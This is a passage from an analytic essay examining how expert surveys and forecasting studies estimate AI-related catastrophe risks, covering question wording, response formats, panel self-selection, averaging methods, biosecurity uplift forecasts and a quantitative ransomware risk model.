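The jump from 5% to 10% makes the difference look larger than it was. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can stay at 5% while opinions shift, then jump to 10%. Grace and colleagues report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The 51% must come from the question about control, since a median of 10% requires at least half of the answers to be 10% or higher. If a few dozen of those 661 people had answered 5% instead of 10%, the median would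 have matched the others.

Grace argues that the main result is robust because every version had a median of at least 5%. That is fair if the claim is only that many AI researchers don't consider extinction a negligible risk. The result is less reassuring for comparing pathways, because a question naming one pathway produced a higher estimate than a question covering all of them.

Wording had an even larger effect on the survey's forecasts of automation. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Grace lists inconsistency between wordings among the survey's most serious weaknesses.

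The team repeated the survey in 2024 with nearly identical questions. The new answers can show whether respondents again considered loss of control more likely than extinction from AI in general.

### Percentages and odds

Someone who thinks an event has a one-in-a-million chance has to write 0.0001% on a form that asks for a percentage. Few people are used to such numbers, and many will round up to 1%, which is 10,000 times too high. Odds such as "1 in 1,000,000" are easier to write and perhaps easier to imagine.

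The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, asked members of the public for the probability of human extinction in two formats. According to Grace, some respondents first saw examples of rare events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their answers were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those in the ordinary format. Six full orders of magnitude is the difference between 5% and 1 in 20 million.

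This is by far the largest wording effect discussed here. But the experiment both switched the response format from percentages to odds and added examples. The lightning example may have helped people understand small probabilities, or it may have acted as an anchor. Someone who has just read "1 in 300,000" may feel that human extinction must be rarer than a death by lightning, and give a lower probability for that reason alone. To separate the effects of the two changes, researchers would need one group that answers in odds without examples and another that sees the examples but answers in percentages.

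Grace gives several reasons for doubting that respondents who wrote 5% meant a tiny probability. People who round a tiny probability to a whole number should write 0% or 1%. Many respondents gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if those answers were also failed attempts to write a very small number. If the mistake were only a matter of format, further thought should have corrected it, but researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of advanced AI gave figures similar to or somewhat higher than those of other respondents.

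The point about rounding is convincing but limited, since people could also choose 5% because it sounds low. The comparison with researchers who had thought more is weaker, because people who worry about AI have more reason to think about it. Grace makes a stronger point when she says that a lower answer isn't necessarily better. Superforecasters have far more practice with probabilities than the public, and their median for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.38%, or about 1 in 260. This is well below what the AI researchers said, but tens of thousands of times higher than 1 in 20 million.

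Other experiments also suggest that people overestimate small probabilities. Fischhoff found that even respondents who followed the rule about three independent events tended to give the least likely combinations a higher probability than the calculated one. For instance, three independent events that each have a 10% chance have a 1 in 1,000 chance of all happening, and most people would guess a higher probability.

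The choice between percentages and odds probably matters less for the Delphi study's weapons and cyberattacks category. Its definition of catastrophe includes losses of $100 billion, which many experts consider quite possible, so few of them would have wanted to answer one in a million. Experts who wanted to give a small number could apparently enter decimals, since one answered 0.1%. Rounding up also has little effect on an average of 21%. If half the experts thought the chance was practically zero but wrote 1%, the average would rise by only half a percentage point.

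The response format would matter much more in a survey that asked only about extinction or the death of 10% of humanity from a biological attack, because plausible answers range from a few per cent to less than one in a million. Changing the format could move the median across much of that range.

### What the experts imagined under each scenario

The Delphi experts also had to imagine the world in which each catastrophe might happen. For business as usual, they had to decide what counted as an existing practice. It is unclear whether this included laws that had passed but not yet taken effect, or AI companies' habit of adding new safeguards to each new model. An expert who assumed that safeguards would stay as they were in September 2025 would imagine a more dangerous 2030 than one who expected companies to keep adding them.

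The description of pragmatic mitigations mentioned only "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". Saeri and colleagues kept it short to avoid anchoring experts on a precise figure, and because a detailed scenario would have required assumptions about future policy that many experts might have found unrealistic. With no description at all, some experts would have assumed the best possible policies and others the worst, and nobody could have interpreted the difference. The six people who tested the survey understood the phrase as the researchers intended, to mean realistic measures for the near future.

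In their comments, the panel's experts described very different policies. An expert on dangerous capabilities listed controls on computing power, compulsory tests before release and incident reporting. One who rated misalignment expected much of the improvement to come from slowing AI progress and forcing AI laboratories to adopt basic security. For weapons and cyberattacks, one expert imagined that attackers and defenders would reach a balance because they had the same capabilities, but still expected attacks at the catastrophic level, followed by better rebuilding. On power centralization, another assumed the measures would address safety rather than competition and so would hardly help.

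With pragmatic mitigations, the estimates for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks are both 12%. The experts may have had different policies in mind for each, such as compulsory testing for one and stronger cyberdefences for the other, so the matching estimates don't necessarily mean that the same policies would work equally well against both. One panellist objected to the term "cost-effective", arguing that nobody in nuclear safety saves money on security and that AI needs the same approach. An expert who accepts that argument will expect little from a scenario that rules out expensive measures.

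Another panellist noticed that the group's estimates for overreliance on AI fell by about five percentage points between the scenarios, and asked how much "cognitive bias" lay behind a reduction by "a round number like 5-10%". People who see the same question again with mitigations added know that their second answer should be lower. If they aren't sure by how much, they may take off five or ten points out of habit. One expert who rated the loss of human agency did cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 5%, but explained that low-cost controls rarely address the slow, systemic failures this expert feared.

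The overall results are consistent with experts making similar reductions whenever they saw the words "pragmatic mitigations". The estimated chance of catastrophe fell by eight to ten percentage points for dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, competitive dynamics, and misalignment. Mean severity fell in all 24 categories, always by between 0.36 and 0.53 on the five-point scale. An expert who moved 44 of her 100 points down by one level would produce the typical fall of 0.44. Such a habit would be less surprising than practical policies being about equally effective against toxic content, unemployment and bioweapons.

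Experts may instead have thought about each risk carefully and arrived at similar reductions because the scenario gave them little reason to distinguish between categories. The reductions were statistically significant for all 24 risks, so they weren't random noise, but they could also be significant if most of the panel had simply subtracted a round number from their earlier answers. Giving each scenario to a different half of the experts would be a better test, because nobody would have an earlier answer to subtract from. If the gap between the groups were much smaller than nine points, a good part of the published reduction would have come from showing people both scenarios.

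### Measuring the effect on weapons and cyberattacks

Researchers could directly measure several of these effects on estimates for the weapons and cyberattacks category by randomly assigning experts to four versions of the survey. All four would use the same definition of catastrophe, the same five-year period and the business-as-usual scenario.

| Form | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|
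| One combined category, with 100 points over five levels, as in the Delphi study | The starting point for comparison |
| Separate questions about cyberattacks and weapons, each with five levels, and a question about the chance of both catastrophes | The effect of splitting the category |
| One combined category, with a single percentage for catastrophe | The effect of the five levels |
| One combined category, with odds of "1 in X" for catastrophe | The effect of odds, compared with the single percentage |

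Experts given the split form would also need to estimate the chance that both catastrophes happen. The researchers could then calculate the chance of at least one and compare it with the estimate for the combined category. If the combined form produced 21% and the split form 30%, splitting would have added about nine percentage points. The researchers would have to use answers given before anyone saw the group's results, since seeing those results would pull experts towards the numbers from one form.

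The main obstacle is that only 84 people on the Delphi panel claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks. If all of them rated the category, the width of its 95% interval implies that individual answers had a standard deviation of about 29 points. With 42 experts on each of two forms, the averages would have to differ by more than 12 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. An 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference would require about 530 experts per form, or more than 2,000 for all four forms.

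A survey would need fewer experts if all of them also rated another category, such as misalignment, with the same wording and response scale. Some experts give high probabilities to every risk, and researchers could use the shared question to adjust for that. If answers to the two questions had a correlation of 0.7, the adjustment would cut the required number of experts roughly in half.

Even 1,000 specialists in AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would be hard to find, but thousands of AI researchers have answered AI Impacts' surveys. Most of these researchers know much less about malware or pathogens than the Delphi experts do. Fox and Clemen found that the less people know about a subject, the more they rely on splitting probability equally among the options, so a test with AI researchers would probably overstate how much the five levels affect specialists' estimates.

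## Who answers and how the answers are averaged

The 84 specialists in weapons and cyberattacks who answered that question had chosen to join a survey about the harms of AI, and then said they knew this category well enough to rate it. People who worry about AI may have been more likely than others to take either step. If so, the panel's average was higher than the average among all experts would be, whichever averaging method was used.

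### How the panel came together

Saeri and colleagues recruited experts in four ways. They emailed people from a database of conference attendees, authors and professional contacts, asked participants to nominate colleagues, published a form for self-nominations, and approached others through professional networks. They could track responses only for the first two. Of the 826 people they invited in those two ways, 163 (20%) completed the survey. If all 163 belong to the final panel of 272, the other 109 came through the form and the networks. It is not known how many people saw those invitations and didn't respond.

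A low response rate doesn't bias the results if respondents and non-respondents hold similar views. AI Impacts had a response rate of only 15%, but its invitation didn't mention risk, and it compared respondents with non-respondents afterwards. The Delphi study looked for people who already worked on AI's harms. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk, and 99% had the job experience. People rarely spend two years working on a danger they don't think is real, so this pool probably leans towards concern even if everyone in it responds. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that the volunteers may be more worried than experts in general.

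The panelists may not all have feared every risk. An expert on biased hiring software may well find AI-designed pathogens far-fetched, but the second step would probably have kept her from rating weapons and cyberattacks.

### Rating only familiar risks

Experts rated the severity only of categories they claimed to know, and 120 of them claimed dangerous capabilities. But the average expert claimed between eight and nine of the 24 categories (2,296 claims in total).

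The weapons category also combines subjects that few people know equally well. Someone who studies malware could honestly claim expertise in the category and then have to estimate the chance of a catastrophic biological attack, a subject she might know no better than a layperson. The rule excludes people who know nothing about any part of a category, but each expert may still be guessing on half of it.

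A small example shows how the rule can raise an average. Suppose half of all AI specialists put the chance of a weapons or cyber catastrophe at 30% and the other half at 5%. If everybody answers, the average is 17.5%. If the worried half are twice as likely to claim the category, it becomes

(2 × 30% + 1 × 5%) / 3 = 21.7%,

although nobody's opinion has changed. Worry could produce such a difference because people choose to study what frightens them, or because they read more about it afterwards. Saeri and colleagues suspect that experts may be particularly concerned about their own sub-areas. The bias could also go the other way in some fields, since a biologist who has watched many experiments fail may be less impressed by a chatbot's instructions than an outsider would be.

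The researchers accepted this risk because they wanted a ranking. They argue that telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that generalist forecasters lack. This is a good reason to ask specialists which attacks AI makes easier, but a weaker reason to trust them on whether the chance of catastrophe is 2% or 20%, which depends at least as much on skill with probabilities. The rule also partly undermines the ranking, because a different self-selected group rated each category. One category can rank above another because its specialists are more pessimistic. Asking every expert to rate one randomly chosen category outside their expertise would have shown how large this difference in pessimism was.

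### Three worries each

The question about top concerns did not have this problem, because everyone could choose from all 24 categories. Respondents could pick up to three that they were most concerned "about causing harm over the next 5 years". If they had picked at random, at most 12.5% of them would have chosen each category, on average.

Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralization (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities got 21.6%, the same as the loss of a shared sense of reality. Dangerous capabilities were half a point higher than weapons and cyberattacks in the probabilities, but about five points lower here.

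The limit of three choices may explain much of this. In the severity question, an expert who fears an AI-assisted bioweapon can give 20% to both categories, because a high answer for one doesn't limit her answer for the other. With only three choices, picking both would use two of them on the same fear, and "weapons" describes that fear more plainly than "dangerous capabilities" does. The question also covers harm in general, which favours cyberattacks because they already do harm every day. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside people's own expertise may have stood out because they were vivid. Experts favouring their own subject can't explain the result, because more of the panel claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities (44%) than in weapons and cyberattacks (31%).

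The lead is probably only 11 people, though. The paper says that all 272 experts saw this question, but no whole number out of 272 rounds to 21.6%. The published shares fit 213 respondents, close to the 214 who completed all three rounds. If 213 people answered, 57 chose weapons and cyberattacks and 46 chose dangerous capabilities. A difference that small could easily be due to chance unless at least 36 of the 46 chose both.

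### One panel, three averages

Imagine ten experts, eight of whom put the chance of a catastrophe at 5% and two at 85%. There are several reasonable ways to turn their answers into one number:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean | 21% |
| Geometric mean of odds | about 12% |
| Median | 5% |

The mean is (8 × 5% + 2 × 85%) / 10. The median is the middle answer when all ten stand in order. (With ten answers, it lies halfway between the fifth and sixth, which are both 5%.)

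For the geometric mean, one first converts each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p). An answer of 5% becomes 1/19, or 0.053, and 85% becomes 5.67. One then multiplies the ten odds together, takes the tenth root and converts the result back:

(0.053⁸ × 5.67²)^(1/10) ≈ 0.134, and 0.134 / 1.134 ≈ 12%.

The right method depends on the purpose. Someone who believes that one of the ten experts is right, but has no idea which, should use the mean. There is then an 80% chance that the right estimate is 5% and a 20% chance that it is 85%, which averages to 21%. The median is better for finding out what a typical panellist thinks. It is 5%, and would still be 5% if the two pessimists had answered 20% instead of 85%.

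The geometric mean suits people who think the difference between 5% and 0.1% matters. If one of the eight lowers her answer from 5% to 0.1%, the geometric mean drops from 12% to 8%, while the mean falls only from 21% to 20.5% and the median doesn't change. But a single answer of 0% would make the panel's combined odds zero. At least one Delphi expert gave a category no chance of catastrophe, so researchers who used this method would have to replace such answers with a small number, and their result would depend on the number they picked.

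The 21.5% and 21.0% are means, and MIT FutureTech's results website also shows the average allocation of points. Readers can calculate the medians from the public raw data. If everyone who claimed a category also rated it, the published intervals correspond to standard deviations of about 27 points for dangerous capabilities and 29 for weapons and cyberattacks.

The standard deviations are larger than the means. Since nobody can answer less than 0%, such a spread requires some answers far above 21% and many below it. If the answers followed a beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0% and 100%, the medians would be about 9% for dangerous capabilities and 5% for weapons and cyberattacks. These medians are not survey findings. People tend to give round numbers, which a smooth curve doesn't capture, and some other distributions with the same mean and spread have medians close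 to 20%. Still, the two categories may well have nearly equal means but clearly different medians.

### What the rounds did to the answers

Between rounds, the experts saw a form with histograms of the group's answers, anonymous comments and, at the top, a language model's summary of the comments. For misalignment, the summary in the paper's example covered 12 comments, although 125 people had claimed that category. It included the statement that "skepticism dominates" about pragmatic mitigations. Experts who read only the summary would have seen a language model's account of the views of the few who commented.

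Feedback of this kind can correct misreadings and spread good arguments. But people also move their estimates towards the group's just because they can see them, and anonymity doesn't prevent this when a histogram shows which answers are most common.

If each of the ten invented experts moves a quarter of the way towards the panel's mean of 21%, the eight at 5% rise to 9% and the two at 85% fall to 69%. The mean stays at 21%, but the median rises from 5% to 9%. The gap between the two groups shrinks from 80 points to 60, although none of the experts has learned anything about AI. If they instead move a quarter of the way towards the most common answer, the eight stay at 5%, the two fall to 65%, and the mean falls to 17%.

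The pre-filled answers work against this, because only changing a rating took effort. Someone who clicked through the third round without reading looks the same in the data as someone who weighed every comment and kept their ratings. Stable ratings are therefore poor evidence that people had made up their minds, and it's unclear whether the panel ended up closer to agreement or further from it than it would have after careful reconsideration.

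Saeri and colleagues set a test of consensus for other questions, such as who is responsible for a risk. At least 90% of the answers had to lie within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and more than 60% on the median itself (the supplement gives 50% for the second condition). They applied no such test to severity, and so did not test the 21% figures for agreement. Their reason is sound, because each expert had spread points over five levels and had no single answer to compare.

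### What the intervals cover

The study's intervals come from resampling the panel's own answers, so they can measure how much the mean depends on which of those answers are drawn. In the example of the ten invented experts, each sample consists of ten answers drawn at random, with each answer put back before the next is drawn. A sample with no pessimists has a mean of 5%, and one with five has a mean of 45%. Over thousands of samples, the middle 95% of the means run from 5% to 45%.

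That range gives a fair picture of how much the result depends on which ten people are included. The range shrinks with more people, which is the main reason the interval is narrower for dangerous capabilities (120 raters, 9.5 points) than for weapons and cyberattacks (84 raters, 12.4 points). With 120 raters, the interval for weapons and cyberattacks would have been about 10.4 points wide.

Resampling can't add answers from people who ignored the invitation or left the category unticked, and it can't detect a mistake that everybody shares. If a badly worded question had added three points to each of the ten answers, the interval without the mistake would be 2% to 42%, which is three points lower but just as wide. Experts who counted five years of ordinary cybercrime as one catastrophe would shift the real panel's interval in the same way.

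Feedback makes the intervals look more precise than they are. When the invented experts each move a quarter of the way towards their mean, the interval narrows from 40 points to 30. The calculation treats the ten revised answers as independent, although each now partly reflects the other nine.

The paper's ranges estimate the average opinion of people like the panellists. For a weapons or cyber catastrophe, the range is 15.1% to 27.5%, but the real chance could be 1% without contradicting the calculation. The paper calls its ranges confidence intervals in one place and "credible intervals" in another. Statisticians usually keep the second term for a range that has a stated probability of containing the true value, given a model and some prior beliefs, so a reader who knows this might wrongly conclude that the real chance very probably lies within the range.

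### Do specialists forecast better?

How much to trust these people's opinions depends partly on their track record. The Delphi panel has none, but in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists and superforecasters answered the same questions, and the correct answers to some of them are now known.

The two groups' median forecasts for extinction from AI by 2100 were 3% and 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion, with rewards for good arguments, hardly moved either group. They find this less surprising if participants were looking for support for what they already believed than if they were patiently weighing evidence. Seeking such support is safer when no result will embarrass them soon. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for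 the distant future but not for the next few years. The Delphi study's forecasts cover only five years, so they can be checked in 2030, but its experts answered anonymously and therefore risk little embarrassment if they are wrong.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers' analysis, found that specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. The best and worst groups of participants differed in accuracy by 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Educated members of the public trailed the median participant by 1.82 standard deviations. The organisers summarised the analysis in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

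On AI progress the specialists did better, though neither group did well. These are the probabilities that each gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
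| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI, which happened to advance faster than almost anyone had thought, but less accurate on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the specialists' was $3.50. The specialists also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. The specialists' better forecasts of AI progress therefore don't establish that they are also right about catastrophe.

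Forecasting a test score also differs from forecasting a disaster. The AI results support the specialists on how soon systems will acquire dangerous capabilities. Whether somebody then uses those capabilities to kill a million people depends on criminals, governments and defences, which none of the four questions covers.

The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of the various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so a reader can't settle the dispute by siding with the more accurate forecasters.

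Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen, which favored the no-change rule. That rule would give an AI catastrophe a probability of zero, and it would appear accurate every year until one happened.

The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual's forecast by about one standard deviation. This is a reason to ask a group rather than one expert, but it doesn't show that a median would be more accurate than a mean on a question like the Delphi study's, where the few high answers might come from people who are badly mistaken or from the only people who have understood the problem.

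The next set of tournament questions will resolve in 2030, when the Delphi study's five-year period also ends. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The specialists gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

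## Separate estimates for cyberattacks and for weapons

The Delphi panel gave one figure, 21.0%, for weapons and cyberattacks together, but other researchers have estimated the two risks separately. For biology, they asked forecasters how likely a large epidemic is. For cyberattacks, they mostly estimated yearly losses, because attacks happen all the time and no one is sure how much damage AI will add.

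### A forecast for human-caused epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study of how large language models, the systems behind chatbots, might help people make biological weapons. The institute questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. Of the experts, 27 said they knew both biosecurity and laboratory work, and nearly four in five had a doctorate. Everyone estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 killing more than 100,000 people, then estimated it again under various assumptions about AI.

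| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of several teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards | 0.4% |

In the troubleshooting test, called the Virology Capabilities Test, the test-taker has to say what has gone wrong in a laboratory experiment and how to fix it. Under the safeguards in the last row, AI companies keep their models proprietary and make them hard to trick into giving dangerous answers, and the major economies require firms that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to check their customers and orders. With both safeguards, the estimate falls by 0.85 points after rising by 0.95, which removes about nine tenths of the added risk.

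The experts' 0.4% estimate of the risk with safeguards should be compared with the 1.25%, because they assessed the safeguards in a world where AI helps non-experts make influenza. Readers could easily misunderstand this from the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, which gives the 1.5% and then the 0.4% as the level to which safeguards bring the risk back.

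The death threshold is a tenth of the Delphi study's, and the estimates are for a single year. If the risk stayed at 1.5% every year, the chance of at least one such epidemic in five years would be 1 − 0.985⁵, or 7.3%. At 0.3% a year it would be 1.5%. Even the higher figure is about a third of the Delphi panel's 21.0%, and it would be lower with a threshold of a million deaths. So engineered pandemics probably don't account for most of the 21.0%, unless the Delphi experts considered them far more likely than these specialists did.

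### A test result and an epidemic

The study separates a capability from the harm it might enable. Participants estimated when AI would pass each test, how likely an epidemic was overall, and how likely it would be if AI had passed. In the Delphi study, an expert who rated dangerous capabilities had to combine all of this into one number. Two experts could both have answered 10% for opposite reasons, one expecting highly capable AI that rarely leads to disaster and the other expecting weak AI that would be very dangerous if it improved.

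The answers also set a limit on how likely a consistent expert could have thought the test result was. An overall risk can't be smaller than the part of it that comes from one scenario. If p is the chance that AI matches the virologists by early 2026, which is when the question assumed the test would take place, then

p × 1.5% ≤ 0.3%, which means p ≤ 20%.

Medians needn't follow this rule, but most participants did think the result was a long way off, and expected it only after 2030.

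Within months, in spring 2025, the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave the test to OpenAI's o3 model and found that it already matched a group of top virologists. The institute thinks AI has probably also met another of its conditions, strong performance on long questions about biological threats.

Taken literally, this means that an expert who stands by both answers should now put the yearly risk at 1.5%. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a later survey with a lower estimate. In the second half of 2025, after o3 had passed the test, the institute asked 77 people a similar question about 2028. The median was again 0.3%, even though the new question also counted outbreaks that did a trillion dollars of damage. The respondents were a different mix (30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts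 and 17 virologists), and some of them may not have heard about o3. Still, if passing the test multiplied the risk by five, one would expect at least some increase.

The experts in the first study may have put too much weight on the test. They gave a slightly higher risk for AI that does well at troubleshooting questions (1.5%) than for AI that enables half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus (1.25%). The second condition is much closer to an actual weapon, so it should raise the risk more. With only 46 experts, the difference may be noise, but even equal figures would be strange. Perhaps the experts took each condition to mean "AI has become dangerous in biology" and gave roughly the same answer to all of them, in which case the 1.5% doesn't estimate the risk implied by this particular test result.

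A second study, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* from the Centre for the Governance of AI, combines historical cases, expert estimates and base rates from similar events. It assumes that AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and that a separate study of how attackers would operate also gives significant results. Under those conditions, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, which the report equates to about 10,000 expected deaths or 120 billion dollars a year.

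If the 10,000 deaths come from the extra half a percentage point, the average epidemic in this model kills two million people:

10,000 / 0.005 = 2,000,000.

That is above the Delphi study's threshold. The dollar figure comes to $12 million per death, so it's probably a valuation of the lives lost rather than an estimate of losses from closed factories and cancelled flights. A Delphi expert couldn't have counted it as a financial loss. The 0.6% also excludes laboratory accidents and attacks by groups and governments.

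### Novices in a laboratory

All these estimates depend on whether AI helps people do laboratory work, which takes different skills from answering questions about it. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, tested this in 2025 and published the results in February 2026. According to Parry and colleagues, the trial gave 153 novices eight weeks, all the materials they needed and very few instructions. The three most important tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and inserting DNA into cells to produce adeno-associated virus, which laboratories use to carry genes into cells. These are among the steps needed to reconstruct a virus from its genetic code.

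Active Site randomly divided the novices into two groups. Both could use the internet, but only one could use language models. That group had several models from summer 2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. All three tasks were completed by 5.2% of the group with models and 6.6% of the group without them, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Those percentages fit 5 people out of 76 and 4 out of 77. With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a modest benefit. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio of the groups' success rates, so language models might have cut the success rate to a fifth or nearly tripled it. A fivefold benefit, the scale that would worry biosecurity experts most, is very unlikely.

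Before the results were in, Parry and colleagues asked their 77 forecasters to predict them:

| Group | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Virologists made the least accurate forecasts, mainly because they overestimated how many novices would succeed without AI. After years of doing this work, they may have forgotten how hard it is to learn. The superforecasters came closest, but they still expected AI to double the success rate. The groups were small, and the differences between them weren't statistically significant.

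Three months later, 65 of the forecasters saw the results and could revise their estimates of an outbreak in 2028. Twenty-six lowered them, thirty left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, a small drop given that the typical forecaster had expected AI to more than double the success rate. But novices were never the only concern, and the question included laboratory leaks, which can happen without AI. The middle half of the original estimates also spanned a factor of 200, from 0.005% to 1%, and forecasters at the bottom of that range could lower theirs only slightly.

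The forecasters also gave estimates for other possible results. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without, their median estimate for an outbreak would be 0.7%. If half of the novices succeeded, it would be 1.3%, close to the earlier panel's 1.25% for AI that helps half of all non-experts make influenza. So the two panels roughly agreed on how dangerous capable novices would be. The trial casts doubt on whether an AI that scores well on a virology test can enable a novice to do the work.

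The trial's result applies only to beginners using the AI of summer 2025. A trained biologist who is stuck on one step might benefit far more from a model that is good at troubleshooting. The trial also did not measure whether anyone wants to start an epidemic.

### A ransomware attack, step by step

Researchers can estimate cyber risk in more detail because they have records of past attacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models for SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. The scenarios range from an amateur who redirects invoices to a top intelligence agency that steals missile designs. Each model multiplies four factors:

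expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

One of the nine is about criminal groups of about ten people who extort companies with 75 to 250 employees. A group breaks in through a flaw in software exposed to the internet, copies the company's data, encrypts its files, and demands money to unlock the files and keep the data secret. The first set of estimates is for a world where AI gives the attackers no real help.

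| Factor or step | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of criminal groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Break in | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Run malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gain administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Find valuable data and systems | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Spread through the network | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Collect the data | 75% | 90% | 95% |
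| Keep control of the malware | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Copy the data out | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Encrypt the files | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Get paid | 15% | 30% | 50% |

To estimate the number of attackers, Murray and colleagues started from the ransomware business as a whole, because nobody has a register of criminal groups. Large gangs rent out their software to "affiliates", who carry out the attacks. The researchers assumed 700 affiliates and narrowed them down in steps. About 200 were groups of the right size, 80 of those attacked companies of the right size, 32 of those both stole and encrypted data, and 10 of those broke in through software flaws. Some of the fractions kept at each step come from security companies' reports, and others are guesses.

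Murray and colleagues settled on an estimate of 200 attempted attacks a year for a group of ten. Based on the working time each attack takes, such a group could manage about 150. The estimate based on records of successful attacks was 350, and the one based on a guess at how often a group needs to get paid to stay together was 400. These two higher figures assume that about 10% of attacks succeed technically, but the most likely values for the steps from breaking in to encrypting the files multiply to only 6.4%. The inconsistency is fairly small, but a 6.4% success rate would imply about 550 attempts from the same records.

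A failure at any step ends the attack, and each percentage assumes the previous step succeeded. Multiplying the percentages, including the one for payment, gives about a 1.9% chance of success.

Ten groups making 200 attempts each would succeed technically 128 times a year and get paid 38 times. At the scenario's assumed ransom of around 100,000 dollars, they would collect about 3.8 million dollars. The damage would be larger because victims also lose business and have to repair their systems. But even if every successful attack cost its victim a million dollars, the yearly total would be 128 million dollars, less than a hundredth of what it would take to reach the Delphi study's financial threshold over five years.

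### Adding AI to the model

Murray and colleagues then asked how each number would change if the attackers had unrestricted use of an AI system at a given level of ability. They measured ability with two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real flaws that companies paid people to find. Experts looked at a task, assumed that an AI could solve it and everything easier, and estimated how often criminals with that AI would get past a given step.

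Gains at different steps multiply. Suppose AI raises the number of groups from 10 to 12, attempts from 200 to 240, the chance of breaking in from 60% to 70%, and the chance of running malicious code from 50% to 60%. Each change looks minor, but together they double the expected loss:

1.2 × 1.2 × 1.17 × 1.2 ≈ 2.0.

Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts whom the researchers approached provided estimates for the ransomware model. Each expert had to estimate ten factors at five levels of AI ability, give a range and a written reason for each of the 50 estimates, and then revise them after a discussion led by superforecasters. Steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time kept their baseline values. The experts mostly agreed about probabilities but disagreed much more about the number of attackers and the damage. One gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, which would mean that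 AI hinders criminals, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

All the estimates of AI's effect in the other eight models came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, which played five invented specialists, such as a malware engineer and a threat analyst. A human expert then checked them for implausible values.

The AI available in October 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest relative increase was for amateur phishing, where criminals send deceptive emails. AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks would raise the losses further. None of the four factors explained most of the increase across scenarios, so AI seems to help criminals carry out more attacks as well as better ones. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and don't recommend using the exact figures for decisions.

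One weakness of the phishing result is that neither benchmark tests whether AI can deceive people, so the simulated experts had to infer how much AI helps with a fraudulent email from how well it solves programming puzzles. They also argued that AI can already personalise emails and research its targets, so their answer may still be right, but in that case the benchmark contributed little to it. An earlier paper from the same research programme, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), points out that AI evaluations measure capabilities in isolation, without a clear link to real-world risks. Asking experts to estimate that link makes it explicit, but the estimate is still their opinion.

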